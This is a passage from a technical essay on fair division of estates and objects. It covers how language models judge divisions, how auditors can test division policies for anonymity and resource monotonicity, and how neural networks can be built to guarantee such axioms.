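The answer format may explain part of the conflict. Cookson and colleagues told the models to list each object with its recipient and leave out any reasoning. Hosseini and Khanna let the models answer freely, then used a second prompt to extract the division. When they instead asked for a list of objects and recipients from the start, several models more often gave each object to whoever valued it most, and the most common answer changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. The random problems also differed. Some people in them placed a higher total value on the objects than others did, which makes an efficient division more unequal.

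In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models judged a share assigned to them instead of dividing anything themselves. Each problem had four people and ten objects, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who had seen the same problems. Most of the models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did, and divisions with weaker guarantees less often. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with individual people 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the much smaller Phi-4-14B.

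The wording of the question also affected the answers. People accepted their share 73 per cent of the time when asked whether it was acceptable, but kept it only 31 per cent of the time when offered a swap. The figures for GPT-5.6-Terra were 30 and 26 per cent, while those for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 25 to 46 per cent. These results suggest that a preference for envy-freeness persists in newer models, but a model that judges its own share strictly may still divide other people's money differently.

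### Names, order and wording as inputs

Unlike a network that receives only claims and an estate, a language model can treat Ana differently from Ben because of their names. The names, the order of the list and every other word in the prompt are inputs, so anonymity has to cover all the ways of exchanging the claimants' names and positions.

Hosseini and Khanna's results include a clear failure. In one problem, Claude gave the same division in 77 per cent of its answers, but that division's share fell by 73 percentage points when the researchers changed only the order in which the prompt listed the people. With 100 answers to each version, chance cannot plausibly explain a change this large. In *How Fair Are AI Decisions About People?* (Manhattan Institute, 2026), David Rozado swapped demographic details between two candidates for outcomes such as promotions and layoffs, and found that these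 details can also influence models' choices.

A policy can satisfy anonymity and still respond to the rest of the wording. People judge salaries and pensions differently, and a policy may reasonably do so too. Cookson and colleagues found that results changed little whether the prompt described objects for people, heirlooms for siblings or machines for teams. An auditor testing an axiom other than anonymity should still hold the story fixed, like any other extra input.

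### Axioms for random awards

One bad comparison proves a violation only if the policy always gives the same awards for the same problem. If awards vary between runs, a claimant can get less from a larger estate by chance. There are two natural ways to restate resource monotonicity for such a policy:

- **For averages:** when the estate grows, no claimant's average award falls.
- **For distributions:** when the estate grows, no claimant's chance of getting at least t falls, for any amount t.

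The condition on distributions implies the one on averages, but not the reverse. Suppose two people claim 100 each, and a policy always gives them 50 each when the estate is 100. When the estate is 120, a coin toss decides which of them gets 100 and which gets 20. Each person's average award rises from 50 to 60, but each now has a 50 per cent chance of getting only 20.

The same policy treats equals equally on average and in distribution, although one of them gets five times as much as the other whenever it tosses the coin. If the policy runs once and its answer is final, the auditor should test distributions and report how unequal single answers are. Averages are enough if an organisation runs the model many times and gives each person their average award. This resembles Abraham and Avraham-Re'em's average-of-awards rule, which averages all possible sets of awards as if they were equally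 likely. However, averaging can destroy consistency, as it does for a mixture of the proportional rule and constrained equal awards (CEA).

To test consistency, the auditor must also decide whether to ask about the remaining claimants in the same conversation or a new one. A model that picks a rule at random in each new conversation may keep that rule throughout the conversation, so it could pass if the auditor asks both questions in one conversation but fail if the second is asked in a new one.

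Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, but Han and colleagues note that several advanced reasoning models fix the temperature at 1. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may change its answer when the prompt lists the claimants in a different order.

### A test of resource monotonicity

Claims of 100, 200 and 300 are a risky test case because the Talmud's division for them is probably in a model's training data. Reciting that division can cause a violation of resource monotonicity. If a model divides an estate of 190 proportionally, the largest claimant gets 95. If it then recites the Talmud's answer of (50, 75, 75) for an estate of 200, that claimant gets 20 less although there is more to share.

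A suitable test therefore includes estates just below the famous ones, for example 90, 100, 190, 200, 290, 300, 400 and 500. The prompt could be:

> A company has closed. It owes Ana €100, Ben €200 and Carla €300, and all three debts are valid. It has €190 left. Decide the fairest way to divide the €190 among them. Nobody may get more than they are owed, and the amounts must add up to €190.

Only the estate changes between the two sides of a comparison. For each estate, the auditor writes 36 versions of the prompt, one for each combination of the six ways to assign the names to the claims and the six orders in which to list the people. Running each version ten times, each in a new conversation, gives 360 answers per estate and 2,880 in total. The auditor should send the prompts for all estates in random order, use the same version of the model throughout, and extract the amounts in a separate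 step. If the deployed system requires a fixed answer format, the test should use that format instead.

For each claim, the auditor compares the average awards at neighbouring estates. Let d be the average at the smaller estate minus the average at the larger one, and let s and s′ be the standard deviations of the awards at the two estates. The standard error of d is

SE = √((s² + s′²)/360).

The result counts as a violation for averages if d is greater than 1 + 3·SE, where the 1 allows €1 for rounding. The test makes 21 comparisons, one for each of the three claims in each of the seven pairs of neighbouring estates. With a limit of three standard errors, the chance of any false alarm is below about 3 per cent.

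The table shows this test applied to the largest claimant under three hypothetical models. The coin-tossing model uses either CEA or constrained equal losses (CEL), picked at random each time.

| How the model divides | Average from 190 | Average from 200 | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proportionally | 95 | 100 | No |
| By CEA or CEL, on the toss of a coin | 104.2 | 108.3 | No |
| Proportionally, but recites the Talmud half the time at 200 | 95 | 87.5 | Yes |

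An auditor who compared one answer at each estate would see the coin-tossing model cut the largest claimant's award by 78.3 in a quarter of comparisons. These drops are noise, because the model uses each rule equally often at both estates and both rules are resource monotonic. For the model that recites the Talmud, the standard error is about 0.7, so the limit is about 3, and the drop of 7.5 clearly exceeds it.

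To test distributions, the auditor takes the share of answers that award at least t at the smaller estate and subtracts the share that award at least t − 1 at the larger one. A difference of more than 13 percentage points for any t counts as a violation, a threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm across the 21 comparisons below 5 per cent. The model that recites the Talmud also fails this test, because it always gives the largest claimant at least 95 from an estate of 190 but gives at least 94 from an estate of 200 only half the time.

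Repeating the test with claims of 90, 210 and 300 can show whether the violation occurred because the model recognized a textbook problem. These claims also sum to 600, so the same estates can be used. If the drop between estates of 190 and 200 disappears, the model was probably reciting the textbook answer. The original violation still counts, because real claimants can have the same claims as those in the textbook.

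Some answers will be unusable because the model refuses or the amounts do not sum to the estate. The auditor should report the number of unusable answers for each estate and should not rescale the amounts, since that would hide an error that affects claimants. If many are unusable, the auditor can check whether the conclusion changes when each missing award is set to zero or to the full claim.

A model that passes may still have violations too small for the test to detect. When the standard error is about 1, the test usually finds drops of 5 or more but often misses drops of 3. Averaging over all 36 versions could also hide a drop that affects only Ana, or only whoever comes last in the list. As a first check for this, the auditor can use the same answers to compare the awards for a given claim across names and positions. Because each version has only ten answers per estate, the auditor should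 collect new answers for any version that looks suspicious before reporting a violation.

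## Building the axioms into the network

A designer can choose an architecture that satisfies the axiom whatever its weights are, instead of testing or verifying a finished policy. The proof then applies to every network with that architecture, so it still holds after retraining and on problems unlike any in the training data.

### Symmetry

A fully connected layer for three claimants has nine weights, and nothing makes the first claimant's weights match the second's. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, use a layer with only two weights, a and b:

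yᵢ = σ(a·xᵢ + b·Σxⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the number for claimant i, the sum runs over all claimants, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. With a = 1 and b = −0.1, claims of (100, 200, 300) become (40, 140, 240). Reversing the claims reverses the output to (240, 140, 40), because reordering the claims doesn't change their sum. Zaheer and colleagues prove that a layer of this kind is equivariant only if its weights follow this pattern. A stack of equivariant layers is also equivariant, and the estate can be an extra input that is the same for every claimant. The graph network trained on votes shares its functions among players in a similar way.

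In principle, this does not reduce accuracy when the target is itself anonymous. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) cites a proof by Segol and Lipman that networks built from such layers can approximate any continuous equivariant function.

In *A Permutation-Equivariant Neural Network Architecture For Auction Design*, Rahme, Jelassi and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary auction network, without the constraint, on 500,000 samples with four bidders and five items. Relabelling the bidders and items typically changed its revenue by 3.8 to 15 per cent of the estimated optimum. Their equivariant network avoids this by construction, and in a smaller auction it generalised from only 20 training samples, while the ordinary network did not. It can also run with any number of bidders, but it did not perform well when that number differed from the number used in training. Shared weights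 therefore make it possible to test a division policy for consistency, but they do not guarantee that it will pass.

A designer who already has an ordinary network can instead average its outputs over relabellings of the input, the method that made the voting networks neutral. *Benefits of Permutation-Equivariance in Auction Mechanisms* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to auctions. Reordering the input only reorders the terms of the mean, so the result is equivariant. If the awards from every run respect the claims and sum to the estate, the mean awards do too. With five bidders and one item, averaging a trained network's outputs cut the average gain from misreporting from 0.00016 to 0.00007 and left revenue unchanged at 0.658.

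That took 120 runs per decision. Ten claimants would need 3,628,800 runs, and fifteen would need more than a trillion. Averaging over only a random sample of orders gives no guarantee.

Sorting the claims, running the network once and returning each award to its claimant takes much less computation, but it can make awards jump at ties. Suppose the network gives 60 to the smaller of two claims near 100 and 40 to the larger. If one claimant asks for 100 and the other raises their claim from 99.9 to 100.1, the second claimant's award drops from 60 to 40. Splitting the money equally at an exact tie restores equal treatment, but awards still jump on either side of the tie.

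When each claimant has two or more numbers, such as a claim and a date, even the sorting step has jumps. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that an unweighted average over orders always preserves continuity only if it includes every order. Weighted averages need far fewer orders, at most 100 for ten claimants with two numbers each. That bound applies to a single output that ignores the order, and separate awards for each claimant take more care. For a new policy, an equivariant network is usually simpler.

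### Monotonicity

The oldest way to make a network monotone is to forbid negative weights. For resource monotonicity it works as follows.

1. For each weight that must not be negative, the program stores an unrestricted number w and uses w² as the weight. Training can then adjust w freely.
2. In the first layer, only the weights on the estate need this treatment. When the estate rises and the claims stay the same, no sum in this layer falls.
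3. The activation function never falls as its input rises, so no output of the first layer falls either.
4. In every later layer all the weights are squares, so the same argument carries through to the awards.

*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this induction for a network with one input. However, *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) points out that a network with ReLU activations and non-negative weights can produce only convex functions, whose slope never decreases.

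Under that restriction, a network that exactly met the definition of a division rule could compute only the proportional rule. If every award is convex in the estate and the awards sum to the estate, then each award equals the estate minus a convex function, so it is also concave. Only a straight line is both convex and concave. The award must go from zero to the full claim cᵢ as the estate E goes from zero to the total claims C, so it equals cᵢE/C.

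Adding a reflected ReLU, −ReLU(−z), which bends the other way, fixes this. In the running example, the smallest claimant's award under constrained equal awards (CEA) is 100 − ReLU(100 − E/3), which rises to 100 at an estate of 300 and then stays there. Sartor and colleagues prove that three hidden layers that alternate between the two kinds of unit can match any non-decreasing function on any finite set of points.

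Lattice networks store outputs at the points of a grid and interpolate between them. Training keeps each stored value at least as high as the value stored for the next lower estate. With ten grid points per input, a single grid for three claims and an estate has 10,000 entries, but one for ten claims and an estate has 100 billion. To build a certified network, designers train an ordinary network and then use a solver to prove that it is monotone. The guarantee therefore covers only the weights the solver checked, and the solver can be very slow.

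Sartor and colleagues compared these designs on standard data sets in which some inputs should have a monotone effect.

| Design | Reoffending, accuracy (%) | Loan default, accuracy (%) | Heart disease, accuracy (%) | Car fuel economy, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 68.8 | 65.2 | – | – |
| Deep lattice | 67.9 | 65.1 | 86 | 13.3 |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid activation | 69.3 | 65.2 | 89 | 10.3 |
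| Constrained monotonic, three kinds of activation | 69.2 | 65.3 | 89 | 8.4 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5 | 65.4 | 94 | 7.3 |

*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports similar figures, 69.6 per cent on reoffending and 65.5 per cent on loan default, for a network that learns a rising curve on each connection. These comparisons help a designer choose between monotone networks, but they don't measure how much monotonicity itself reduces performance.

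Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained credit-risk models with and without the constraint to measure how it affects predictive performance. The models were boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and the study covered five data sets and three software libraries. Koklev compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The constraint lowered AUC by 0.6 to 0.9 per cent on average, depending on the library. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.5 per cent to a loss of 2.9 per cent.

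The loss was at most about 0.2 per cent on the two largest data sets. The largest losses came from data on Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 inputs and had only 7,352 companies to train on. The error in the predicted probabilities also grew by 13 per cent on that data. Lenders seem to accept such losses, since *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes constrained boosting as the de facto standard in credit modelling.

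The monotonicity constraint can improve accuracy when the target is monotone. Krasnov and colleagues fitted networks to a polynomial that increases with each of its four inputs. The median squared error was 105 for an unconstrained version of their network and 0.01 for the monotone one. All five standard division rules are resource monotonic, so a network that imitates one of them should lose little accuracy under the constraint. A policy trained for reward could lose more. For example, the simplified common-pool rule violated resource monotonicity by design.

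### Keeping awards within the claims and the estate

The awards must also sum to the estate, and each must be between zero and that person's claim. A softmax multiplied by the estate gives the right sum but doesn't cap each award at the claim. With three claimants, equal scores and an estate of 400, it would give 133.3 to someone who claims 100.

When a network's outputs exceed some claims, an obvious repair is to cap each output at its claim and rescale the others until the total is right. This can break resource monotonicity even when the original outputs satisfy it.

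| Estate | Network's outputs | After capping and rescaling | After capping and equal top-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | (150, 20, 30) | (100, 40, 60) | (100, 45, 55) |
| 300 | (150, 120, 30) | (100, 160, 40) | (100, 145, 55) |

The network's outputs sum to the estate, and none of them falls when the estate grows. Capping the first claimant's award frees 50 whether the estate is 200 or 300. When the estate is 200, rescaling divides the remaining 100 between the other two claimants in the ratio 20 to 30, so the third gets 60. When the estate is 300, rescaling divides the remaining 200 in the ratio 120 to 30, so the third claimant's award falls to 40 even though the estate is larger.

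Adding the same amount t to every output before capping, with t chosen so that the awards sum to the estate, avoids this. When the estate grows by d, the outputs grow by d in total. With the old t, the capped awards would grow by at most d, so the new t is at least as large as the old one, and no award falls.

The argument requires outputs that never fall as the estate grows and always sum to the estate. A designer can ensure both by having the network divide each successive unit of money. A softmax produces positive shares that sum to one, and the program adds them up from zero to the estate. This adapts Wehenkel and Louppe's method of building an increasing function by integrating a positive one, which is described in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026). If the network is equivariant, the policy satisfies anonymity and resource monotonicity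 and always respects the claims and the estate. It can approximate any rule with those properties, including random arrival, but with a unit of 1, an estate of 200 requires 200 runs of the network. The design does not guarantee consistency.

### Consistency from a single function

Young's theorem suggests a way to build its axioms into the network. The network learns the function f(c, λ) of a parametric rule, and the policy finds the λ at which the awards sum to the estate. There seems to be no published implementation, so what follows is derived from the theorem and has not been tested.

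To build f, let the network output a positive, continuous function h(c, u) for u between 0 and 1, and define

f(c, λ) = c · ∫₀^λ h(c, u) du / ∫₀¹ h(c, u) du.

For any weights, f is continuous and rises with λ, from zero at λ = 0 to the full claim at λ = 1. The total of the awards therefore rises continuously from zero to C, so exactly one λ makes it equal to the estate.

- **Equal treatment of equals:** two people with the same claim have the same f and the same λ, so they get the same award.
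- **Resource monotonicity:** a larger estate requires a larger λ, which raises every award on a positive claim.
- **Consistency:** when some claimants leave with their awards, the awards of the others at the old λ sum exactly to what is left. The old λ therefore solves the smaller problem, and since only one λ does, nobody's award changes.

For example, let h(c, u) = 1 + k(1 − 2u) with k = (200 − c)/200, so that h is positive for claims between 0 and 400. Then f(c, λ) = c[λ + kλ(1 − λ)]. With claims of 100, 200 and 300, the awards sum to 500λ + 100λ². To divide an estate of 200, the program can start at λ = 0.5, where the total is 275, which is too high. At 0.25 the total is 131.3, which is too low, and at 0.375 it is 201.6, which is slightly too high. Halving the interval further gives λ = 0.3723 and awards of (48.9, 74.5, 76.6), close to the Talmud's. If the largest claimant leaves with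 76.6, the same λ still divides the remaining 123.4 into 48.9 and 74.5.

Training has to account for how changing the weights changes λ. If a small change to the weights would raise the total by d at the old λ, then λ must fall by d divided by the slope of the total with respect to λ. That slope is always positive, so ordinary gradient training works.

The design does not guarantee claims monotonicity or order preservation. In the example, claims of 250 and 300 on an estate of 155.1 receive 78.5 and 76.6, so the larger claim gets less. Making f non-decreasing in the claim as well fixes this. If one person's claim then grows, the total at the old λ cannot fall, so the new λ is no higher than the old one. Nobody else's award rises, so the person whose claim grew gets at least as much as before.

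A lattice is well suited to this because f has only two inputs. The designer can build a table with claims down the side and values of λ along the top. The first column is zero, the last column equals the claims, and no entry is lower than the one above it or to its left. If entries also grow no faster down a column than the claims do, claimants with larger claims lose at least as much as those with smaller ones. A 100-by-100 table works for any number of claimants.

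The parametric family includes rules with flat stretches, such as CEA, which the network can only approximate because h is strictly positive. *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023) lists two members beyond the standard ones, the reverse Talmud and Piniles rules. If the designer also wants both composition axioms, only Schlegel's family remains, and the network has to learn just one number, θ.

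The function f must not receive information about the other claims. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe a rule whose fixed first payment equals the smallest claim. The rule passes consistency checks as long as the claimant with that claim stays, but can fail once that claimant leaves and the payment changes. Giving f the average claim or the number of claimants as an extra input could cause the same problem.

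Averaging the awards of several trained networks, a common way to improve accuracy, would also break consistency. Averaging their functions f before solving for λ preserves consistency, because the average function still rises from zero to the claim.

### Learning the order in a round-robin

In *Learning Fair and Preferable Allocations through Neural Network*, Ryota Maruo, Koh Takeuchi and Hisashi Kashima build a fairness guarantee into a network that divides whole objects instead of money. They start from round-robin, in which people take turns picking their favourite remaining object. The result is always envy-free up to one item. If Ann picks before Bob, she likes each of her picks at least as much as the one Bob makes after it, so she does not envy him. Bob may envy Ann, but removing her first pick ends his envy, because he makes each of his picks before her next one.

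The proof works for any picking order, so a network can choose the order. Suppose Ann values objects A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and Bob values them at 35, 40 and 25. If Ann picks first, she gets A and C and Bob gets B. If Bob picks first, he gets B and C and Ann gets A. Both divisions are envy-free up to one item, and the network can learn from past decisions which one people prefer.

Picking an object is all or nothing, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Maruo and colleagues therefore replace each pick during training with a softmax over the remaining objects, which gives people fractions of them. They soften the sorting of people in the same way. After training, the network uses exact sorting and exact picks. The guarantee holds for all weights, but only with these exact operations.

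They trained the network on 100 artificial examples with 15 people and 5 objects, and in a second experiment with 30 people and 10 objects. The examples followed a rule that maximises the total value to everyone. They compared the network with a fixed-order round-robin and with EEF1NN, an earlier network whose training only penalises envy. Every division by the new network was envy-free up to one item, while EEF1NN failed to achieve this in nearly all cases. The new network also came closer to the example divisions than either alternative, though its lead over the round-robin was smaller with 30 people.

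The examples were a strange target for a fair mechanism. People differed mainly in how highly they valued everything, so the rule usually gave all five objects to one person. A round-robin with 15 people gives each person at most one of the five objects, so it can match such an example on only one object. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether the network learned to put the person who got everything in the example near the front of the picking order. The order matters little when the number of objects is a multiple of the number of people, since everyone then gets the same number.

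Envy-freeness up to one item also does not imply equal treatment. If two people value everything identically, the network breaks the tie by their position in the list, so swapping their positions can change who gets the better object.

### What the guarantee costs

Guaranteeing an axiom excludes every rule that violates it, including some that a designer may want. Random arrival is not consistent, so the network based on f cannot learn it from any amount of data. Because random arrival fails the consistency check by 16.7 in the running example, any consistent and resource monotonic rule must differ from it by at least 8.3 on some award in one of the two problems compared.

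The proofs also assume exact arithmetic and correct code. If the search for λ in the earlier example stops after ten halvings, the total awards can differ from the estate by about 0.6, but after 40 halvings the error is below a billionth. When the program adds up shares of successive units, it must use steps of a fixed size. If it instead cuts every estate into 50 steps, it evaluates the shares at different points for each estate, and the proof no longer applies. LightGBM's built-in monotonicity constraint also failed to prevent some violations in Sharma and Wehrheim's tests.

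Rounding can undo a guarantee even when the code is correct. Suppose a hospital network divides beds in proportion to claims of 6, 6 and 2. It rounds each award down and gives any leftover beds to the claimants with the largest fractional parts. With 10 beds, the exact awards are 4.29, 4.29 and 1.43, which become (4, 4, 2). With 11 beds, they are 4.71, 4.71 and 1.57, which become (5, 5, 1). Adding a bed reduces the smallest claimant's award from 2 to 1. The auditor should test the amounts that people receive after all rounding and adjustments.

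The guaranteed axiom may also be the wrong one. Koklev deliberately reversed the constraints in one set of credit models, so that, for example, a higher income could never lower the predicted risk. The average loss in AUC rose from 0.9 to 8.6 per cent, and on one data set it reached 21 per cent. The reversed models still satisfied their constraints, so testing those constraints would not have revealed that they were wrong.

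A designer can look for such a conflict by training an unconstrained network on the same data. If it predicts new cases much better than the constrained network, the past decisions probably do not follow the axiom. The people who made them may have been unfair, or the axiom may not suit the claims, as when a policy built for debts is used to divide disputed property. Either could produce the same gap in accuracy, so someone has to examine the decisions on which the two networks disagree.
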